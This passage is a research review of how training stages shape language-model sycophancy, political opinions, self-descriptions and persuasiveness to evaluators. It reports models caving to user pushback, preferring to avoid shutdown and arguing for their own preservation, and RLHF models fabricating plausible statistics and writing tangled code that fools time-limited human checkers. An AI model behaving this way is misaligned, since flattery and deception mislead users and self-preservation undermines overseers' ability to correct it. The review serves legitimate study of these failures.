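Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user predicts the effect of optimization. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' released test set, in which the user suggests an answer or objects to one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

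The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer. The team then split the prompts by whether the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and ran best-of-n with a different model that had been through SFT only. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

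Part of this result is guaranteed, because best-of-n has to favour whatever its reward model scores highly. The informative part is that a gap measured on one model's staged answers predicted the drift in another model's natural answers. The staged answers also differ in style, since an instruction to support the user produces warmer and less hedged prose. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so the 30% to 40% may include some prompts on which the reward model rewarded only the style. A few prompts also contain nothing false to agree with, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

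A minority of prompts can still determine the overall trend. Suppose the reward favours correction on 65% of prompts and agreement on 35%, and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time on both. If tuning lowers agreement to 10% on the larger group and raises it to 50% on the smaller one, the overall rate rises from 20% to 24%. A separately trained PPO model was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, although the reward favoured correction on most prompts, but that comparison covers only one strength of tuning.

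### Two reinforcement learning runs

Best-of-n does not change the model itself, so Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy throughout the reinforcement learning stage of Claude 2, which used the same reward model as their best-of-n experiments. Biased feedback and mimicry both increased during training. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had contributed too. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it during training, which did not happen.

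An appendix reports the same measurement on an older assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained against a different reward model. In that run, biased feedback and answers bent toward the user's views increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback increased in both runs.

Under the same reward model, mimicry thus fell with best-of-n and rose with reinforcement learning. The theory allows several explanations. The two experiments started from different models, and the covariance between a trait and the reward depends on the starting model's answers. Both results might lie on one curve that falls and then rises, since reinforcement learning usually goes well beyond 2.5 nats. Reinforcement learning on other prompts may also have taught the model a general habit of going along with the user. Best-of-n cannot do this because it treats each prompt separately. Running best-of-n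 on the checkpoint from which Claude 2's reinforcement learning began would remove the difference in starting models.

### Three open models, stage by stage

A few developers publish a model after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages for SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

They used three benchmarks. SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and challenges the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is the share of correct answers that the model drops. The opinion benchmark describes a user with certain views and counts how often the model sides with them. ELEPHANT measures social flattery in replies to requests for advice. All scores are percentages:

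| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
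| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine is only 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a much larger effect, adding 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT. The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came from the last training stage, which uses reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and no human preferences.

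Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, stressing that every SFT model had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. The 92% comes from Tülu 3 on opinions, where the SFT model scored 84.8 and the preference-tuned model 92.0. It slightly overstates the SFT model's share of the sycophancy, because a model that ignored the user would still side with them about half the time. Measured from 50, the SFT model had 83% of the tuned model's sycophancy.

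They also searched for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they computed a direction in its internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then scored each dataset by how far it pointed in that direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets.

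This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points (standard error 3.4), though it worked well in the other two models. In all three families, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones along the direction, so the preference data did select for it. The number of examples is a poor measure of optimization strength, since DPO learns from the contrast between two answers while SFT imitates one. Much of the SFT data also came from commercial models that had been through preference tuning, and Yang and colleagues could not trace any influence this may have had.

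### How firmly a model holds its answer

Most of these studies count how often a model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this count combines how much the user's claim influences the model with how sure the model was to begin with. They separate the two on multiple-choice questions:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

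push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the user's influence is at least as large as the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one. A model that becomes more confident in all its answers will therefore change them less often, even if users influence it just as much.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how this could distort a dose-response curve. At tilt strength t, tuning adds t times the reward difference to the log-odds between two answers. Suppose that before tuning a model favours the correct answer by 0.7 in log-odds, and a user's wrong suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1 towards the wrong answer, so the model switches. The reward model scores the correct answer 2 points above the wrong one without the suggestion and 0.5 points above it with the suggestion. At a tilt strength of 1,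 the model favours the correct answer by 2.7 without the suggestion and by 0.2 with it. The shift caused by the suggestion has grown from 1 to 2.5, yet the model now keeps the correct answer. Sycophancy would appear to fall if measured by changed answers and to rise if measured by the size of the shift.

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its closest rival by about two to twenty, mostly with little change in accuracy. This sharpening damages calibration. The push toward B from a sentence like "I think the answer is B" varied much less, so tuned models changed their answers less often mainly because they were more confident in them.

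Different sources also influenced base models in much the same order as they influenced the tuned versions. For example, a professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons in each family on four datasets, the base model and its released version agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect had nothing to do with deference, however, since merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

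### Objections in conversation

The pattern changed when the user spoke after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers, changing at most 20% of them at nearly every level of firmness. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly.

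Naming an alternative answer had a much stronger effect. Tuned models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. The OLMo 2 models gave up all of their most confident answers. Qwen2.5, the exception, gave up nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones, so a released model's response to an objection can depend on its confidence.

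Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way in conversation comes from the later stages. This explains much of the disagreement between studies, because those that found sycophancy in base models mostly put the user's view in the prompt, while those that blamed later training mostly had the user push back. The high SycEval scores of base models, which dropped 59% to 78% of their correct answers after a rebuttal, don't immediately fit this conclusion. But those rebuttals supplied reasons and alternative answers. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, switched on about half the questions when the user named another answer, which makes its SycEval score less surprising.

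The largest study in this group, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), suggests that the origin of sycophancy also varies from model to model. It tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. The researchers wrote the model's first answer, a verdict on whether some action was morally wrong, and then had the user either disagree or, as a control, make a neutral remark. The control matters because OLMo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, dropped the prewritten verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

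The rates here count only the extra changes that a contrary opinion caused. For OLMo 3, the rate jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction-like text late in pretraining. K2-Horizon already gave way at its first public checkpoint. Apertus gave way only weakly until supervised fine-tuning, which raised its rate from 10 to 27 points. The rate typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base model and the final one. These base models may have given way more readily than those of Yao and colleagues because the challenged verdicts were not their own.

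Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average rates give in on different questions. A model's checkpoint after the preference stage predicted well which questions the finished model would give in on, beyond what could be predicted from its answers to the neutral remark. For Tülu 3, using this checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Preference tuning can therefore change which questions a model gives in on while leaving the average almost unchanged, and a curve of average sycophancy would not show this.

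### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

In the SycEval results, the preference stage raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate and lowered Tülu 3's. Yao and colleagues found the same contrast between OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to the preference data.

They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo 3 gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in its final version. Over the same stages, Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% and then 5.3%.

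For half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Developers expect the tuned model to learn the difference in quality between the answers, but the larger model also gave way more often when challenged (13.6% of challenges, compared with 0.6% for the smaller one).

DPO can pass on that difference without a single sycophantic example. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

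r(y) = log [p_preferred(y) / p_rejected(y)]

where each p is the probability that the respective model would write the answer y. This reward is high for anything the large model is likelier to do than the small one. When training generalizes it to a conversation in which the user objects, it favours giving way.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs of answers written by different combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the tuned models' rates. Larger writers are often more sycophantic, so size could have been the real cause. The OLMo 2 models help test this because the smaller one gives way more often (46% against 27%). Tuning with the larger model's answers as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected produced a model that gave way 11.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the roles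 were swapped.

Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pairs cut the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%. It is not a remedy, because accuracy on the full set of general-knowledge questions also fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many replies no longer contained a readable answer. The best evidence that the data mattered came from retraining Tülu 3's SFT model on its own prompts with answers from the two Qwen models. The retrained model's rate rose to 27.0%, compared with 7.0% in the official version.

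Searching the preference data would not have revealed the risk of sycophancy. The preferred answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method identified as the most likely causes, but the tuned model was no less sycophantic.

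### A curve for the amount of preference data

Blank and colleagues also tuned OLMo 3 on random subsets of the Qwen pairs, which gives one of the few dose-response curves for sycophancy with more than three points. Each run passed through its data once, so a larger subset also meant more training steps:

| Preference pairs | Gave way to a challenge | Rise per 10,000 extra pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 12.5% | |
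| 10,000 | 14.3% | 1.8 points |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 3.6 |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 3.1 |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 0.8 |
| 125,000 (all) | 38.1% | 2.0 |

Sycophancy rose gradually, with no sign of a threshold. The unevenness at the end may be chance, since each row is a single model and the reported margins of error, at most one point, cover only the sampling of questions. Sycophancy grew in much the same way as the model's ability to rank the preference pairs correctly, which suggests that stopping training early would not have given the developers that ability without the sycophancy.

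The choice of challenge can hide this curve completely. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. A benchmark built only from such challenges would show almost no effect from preference tuning, because the rate was already near its maximum. With milder challenges, the rate more than doubled.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, so the contrast with the rejected answers accounts for much of the effect. Six related methods that also learn from this kind of contrast raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. All the tuned models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only factual multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to flattery or biased feedback.

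### What the GPT-4o episode cannot show

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. The covariance formula shows how a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up clicks could have caused it even if the main reward discouraged flattery. Suppose flattering answers average 0.5 points lower than other answers on the main reward and 1 point higher on the click signal. Mild tuning on the main reward plus a weighted click signal then reduces flattery if the click signal's weight is below 0.5 and increases it if the weight is above 0.5.

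For this episode, there are no such weights to compare, only one release that users found more flattering than the last. This single comparison doesn't show how flattery changes with optimization strength, and the difference could reflect the mix of rewards, the amount of training or the prompts used. Running best-of-n on the previous model at several reward weights would have isolated the effect of the reward. Checkpoints saved during the update would also have shown the effects of training, including habits that spread from one kind of prompt to another. Comparing the two releases, like comparing the published stages of an open model, shows only the combined effect of the data and the amount of optimization.

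## Asking models for their opinions and self-descriptions

Models also express opinions when the user has offered none. To track these opinions, researchers ask a model the same survey questions at different points in its tuning, such as whether immigration should fall or whether the model would mind being shut down. As in the multiple-choice calibration tests, they usually divide the probability of each answer letter by the total probability of all the letters. The result is an opinion distribution, such as 70% for "agree" and 30% for "disagree".

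A 2022 study by Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires of this kind to models with different amounts of RLHF. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that the study found RLHF made models echo users' opinions, express stronger political views and ask not to be shut down. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) adds that this preference for avoiding shutdown grew with more RLHF training. Most later studies compare only two or three training stages.

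### Opinion polls before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's opinion distribution with those of 60 groups of respondents. The agreement score is the average over all questions of

1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

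where the distance is how far along the scale of options one must move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. These are the scores of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base model) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.761 |
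| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The tuned models agreed less than the base model with every group here, including liberals. They moved towards liberals only in the sense that their agreement with liberals fell less.

Part of the loss comes from certainty, since text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability. Suppose 60% of the public answers yes to a question. A model that answers yes 99% of the time scores 0.61, while one that answers yes 40% of the time scores 0.80, even though it favors the minority answer. The score can therefore fall when a model becomes more certain, even if it still favors the same option.

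Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with sharpened versions of each group's answer distribution, in which the most common answer dominates. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Strong optimization should produce this pattern when the reward slightly favours one answer.

The study compares base models with tuned ones, so it does not show how opinions change as optimization strength increases. The models also differ in size and training data. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always move opinions this way. The lean also does not always begin with tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same political direction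 as its tuned versions.

### Whose views tuning favours

Ryan and colleagues compared four chat models with their base versions on 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. After tuning, they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The model's agreement with Americans also grew relative to its agreement with Jordanians and Chinese people, but not significantly relative to its agreement with Germans or Australians. The other models showed similar trends. Meta never released Llama 2's SFT model, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage of tuning caused the shift in that model.

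Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to tune a chat model called Starling. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But after tuning with these rewards, the chat model's own ranking resembled its base model's rather than the reward model's.

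Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts contained few questions that would bring out the reward model's views about countries, so those views had little chance to influence the policy. The covariance formula predicts how biased rewards on a kind of question would shift the ideal policy, but a real policy may not shift if its training prompts never include that kind of question.

### Political lean in reward models

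Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, generated 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The paper tested only reward models, so its results don't directly show how a tuned model's opinions change with optimization strength.

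The team then trained reward models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, after removing the few items with political content. Left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation, though, while left-leaning ones scored higher on climate and labour unions. A simple model based on short word sequences reproduced the left lean on only one of the four datasets, so style does not explain most of the lean.

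The size of the reward gap between left- and right-leaning statements matters as much as its direction. In the team's regression, before adjustments for topic, left-leaning statements scored 0.52 points higher in the ordinary reward models and 0.05 higher in those trained on truthfulness. If a policy is equally likely to give either of two opposing statements before tuning, and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the ideal tuned policy would choose the left-leaning one 99% of the time under the larger gap and 62% under the smaller. These percentages are illustrative, because reward scales differ between models and people rarely ask a chatbot for a bare political statement.

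Some of the lean may come from the reward model's base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same preference data kept different value biases when they started from different base models.

### Following stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' stated opinions changed during SFT and preference tuning. They saved checkpoints throughout both stages for four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Each checkpoint wrote five free-form answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

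Most of the change came early in SFT, and its direction depended on the data. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When it was trained on the synthetic dataset Alpaca, the share of neutral answers barely changed and the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

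The WildChat model came close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the run, or roughly step 540 of about 6,000. Because the team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, the data show when the change happened but not whether it was gradual or abrupt.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data rarely change the values set during SFT. Their abortion results fit this, as no stance moved by more than 13 points. But on climate change, one of the same datasets raised the share of supporting answers by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference policy. These shifts are smaller than the largest one during SFT, but they are not minimal.

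They explain the general stability by the lack of contrast in the data, since the preferred and rejected answers to a question usually take similar stances. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained once with the supporting answers as preferred and once with the opposing ones. For the Llama model that had trained on WildChat, the share of answers taking the preferred stance changed by these percentage points:

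| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

Preference tuning can therefore change a model's stated views drastically when the data contrast those views. Bhatia and colleagues argue that PPO's KL penalty preserves the SFT model's values, and that DPO moves the model only partly away from them. The claim about DPO does not fit the abortion result, in which DPO made a mostly neutral model oppose abortion.

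The comparison of methods is also unfair to DPO, which used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Some of the difference may simply be optimization strength. Nor did PPO always preserve values. In a model that had trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. (The paper prints identical changes for two different Alpaca models, so at least one set must be a mistake.)

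Bhatia and colleagues also varied the KL penalty weight. A smaller weight led to larger changes in stance with PPO, as theory predicts, but to smaller changes with DPO. They attribute the DPO result to the model staying closer to the reference policy, although a smaller weight normally lets it move further away. A likelier cause is the effect Kruzhilov described, in which a small weight also shrinks DPO's gradient, so the model barely changes.

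### Self-descriptions

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced what models write about their own minds. She tested the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 at 32 pretraining checkpoints and after each later stage. The questions covered ten aspects of inner life, such as consciousness, in several wordings, with 25 answers to each version:

| Share of answers | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
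| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies it when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Denies it when the prompt has already denied it | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Refers to itself as an AI, across all wordings | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |

SFT taught the model to write as an AI, and DPO then halved the rate at which the model claimed an inner life. The AI wording came from the post-training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close match for the pretraining data, but about 2,700 times per billion in the SFT data and 4,900 in the preference data.

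Perez and colleagues had found the opposite. As Šekrst describes their result, models with RLHF endorsed claims of consciousness more strongly than models without it. Both findings could be right if the direction of the effect depends on which answers the developers' data favour. In that case, neither is evidence about whether a model is conscious, since the people comparing answers could not observe its internal states.

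Preference tuning can also affect self-related preferences that the model isn't asked about directly. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but many tuned models gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task.

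In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct model, this bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. It never appeared in a parallel reasoning version of OLMo 3, although that model also went through DPO. The Instruct model's preference data paired chat answers, while the reasoning model's paired outputs from a strong and a weak reasoner. As with the stances on immigration, the content of the preference data seems to matter more than preference tuning itself. These results compare only released stages, so they do not show how the bias grows during DPO.

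### How much the wording matters

The prompt can change a model's answer as much as tuning does. In Šekrst's tests, the final OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to "Are you conscious?" When the prompt asked for a one-word answer with no hedging, the model denied consciousness 15 times and claimed it 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed consciousness 19 times.

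The answers also depended on the hidden markers that normally show a chat model whose turn it is. The final model claimed an inner life in 8.0% of its answers to direct questions with the markers and 32.4% without them. A study that gives a base model plain text and a tuned model the chat format therefore mixes the effects of training and format.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found similar problems with the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire with fixed answer options. Models gave substantively different answers when the prompt did not force them to choose an option. Their answers also changed depending on how the prompt forced a choice, how the questions were paraphrased, and whether the models could reply at length.

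Forced-choice questions can hide a model's tendency to avoid answering. In the Pew surveys, the tuned models chose the refusal option as rarely as 1% to 2% of the time, although their developers encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. In the free-form answers Bhatia and colleagues collected, neutrality was one of the main things that changed.

A model's bias towards certain answer letters can also look like an opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models favoured some option letters, especially A, whatever the option said. If A always means "agree", a model that picks A 90% of the time will appear to agree strongly with every statement. If the researcher swaps the options in half the prompts, its average agreement drops to 50%.

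The direction of a model's political lean is more stable than its individual answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire, and seven of its eight models still leaned left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the direction also holds across questionnaires. A dose-response curve based on one fixed wording could still have the wrong size or shape, because tuning may change how a model responds to that wording.

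### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers, and compared the models' self-descriptions with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was only 0.09, with wordiness the partial exception at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that models' agreement with statements about a trait poorly predicted their choices in scenarios built from those statements.

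Tuning may also change how self-descriptions relate to other measures. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic after alignment training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using a questionnaire and a second measure of the same personality traits. The average correlation between the two measures fell from 0.53 to 0.28 after tuning. The same rise in a questionnaire score during tuning therefore does not always correspond to the same change in behaviour.

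Self-descriptions and behaviour can still change together. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The model also argued for its own preservation when tested in 36 interactive scenarios involving events such as shutdown or replacement. In one scenario, a help-desk assistant facing a migration argued clearly for keeping itself but did not refuse or deceive anyone. The training was supervised and aimed at this trait, so the result shows that a change in self-description can spread to behaviour, but not that ordinary preference tuning causes such a change.

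Researchers can also measure a preference for survival without asking about it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides whether a better-performing system should replace an existing one. The model plays the existing system in one version and the replacement in the other, with the same performance figures in both. If its recommendation changes with its role, the figures cannot explain the change. Running this test on successive checkpoints would show whether the tendency to avoid shutdown that Perez and colleagues found in questionnaires also affects decisions.

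Claims about feelings are harder to check because no behaviour would confirm them. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters to detect what the models treat as true. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But training may have shaped the internal representations as well as the answers, so their agreement does not show whether the denials are correct.

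## Experiments on human evaluators: more convincing wrong answers

When a task has known correct answers, which claims about feelings do not, researchers can test whether people's approval of a model's answers still tracks the truth after tuning. It may not when the answers are hard to check.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stands still

A reward model learns from people's judgments, so it scores what evaluators believe is correct. A policy can therefore raise its reward by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. An evaluator's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator judges correct. If a is the model's accuracy, T the share of right answers that evaluators approve and F the false positive rate, then

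approval = a · T + (1 − a) · F

Suppose a model gives 200 answers and is right half the time, both before and after tuning. Evaluators approve 70% of the right answers throughout, but tuning raises their false positive rate from 41% to 65%:

| | Approved before | Rejected before | Approved after | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 wrong answers | 41 | 59 | 65 | 35 |

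After tuning, evaluators approve 67.5% of answers, up from 55.5%, although accuracy has not changed. Only 52% of the approved answers are correct, down from 63% before tuning.

The formula also implies that one extra point of accuracy raises approval by T − F, which is 0.29 points before tuning. One extra point on the false positive rate raises it by 1 − a, or 0.5 points. Accuracy adds less to approval as a model gets better at making wrong answers convincing. After tuning, wrong answers look nearly as good as right ones, so an extra point of accuracy raises approval by only 0.05 points.

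### Reading and programming under time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured these rates with human evaluators. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it and two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

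The team used PPO to tune two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

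The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. They did not know which model had produced an answer, and earned more for correct judgments. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
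|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance on a two-option question.

Each additional wrong answer that evaluators approve raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while each additional right answer they approve raises approval and lowers errors. If accuracy stayed exactly constant, the increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates. This increase is 10.8% of all answers for reading with the task-specific reward, 8.4% for reading with the general reward and 14.4% for programming. It accounts for nearly all of the rise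 in approval in the last two cases. In the first case it exceeds the total rise in approval, because evaluators also approved fewer right answers.

The team calculated false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, a model that improved on easy questions would be left with errors on hard ones, which people find more difficult to spot. This left about 100 wrong answers per rate, so each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be chance. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the reading experiments and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Carelessness did not cause it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

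### What the persuasive errors looked like

Both reading models made up evidence, but the untuned model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The tuned model made up plausible statistics and quotations, and one evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing with it. It also argued consistently for its choice, while the untuned model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The tuned model's faulty reasoning was also harder to notice.

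The tuned programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the tuned model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the untuned model's passed 58%. The evaluator found the mistake in the untuned program because its structure was clear, but approved the tuned one because it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The tuned model also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

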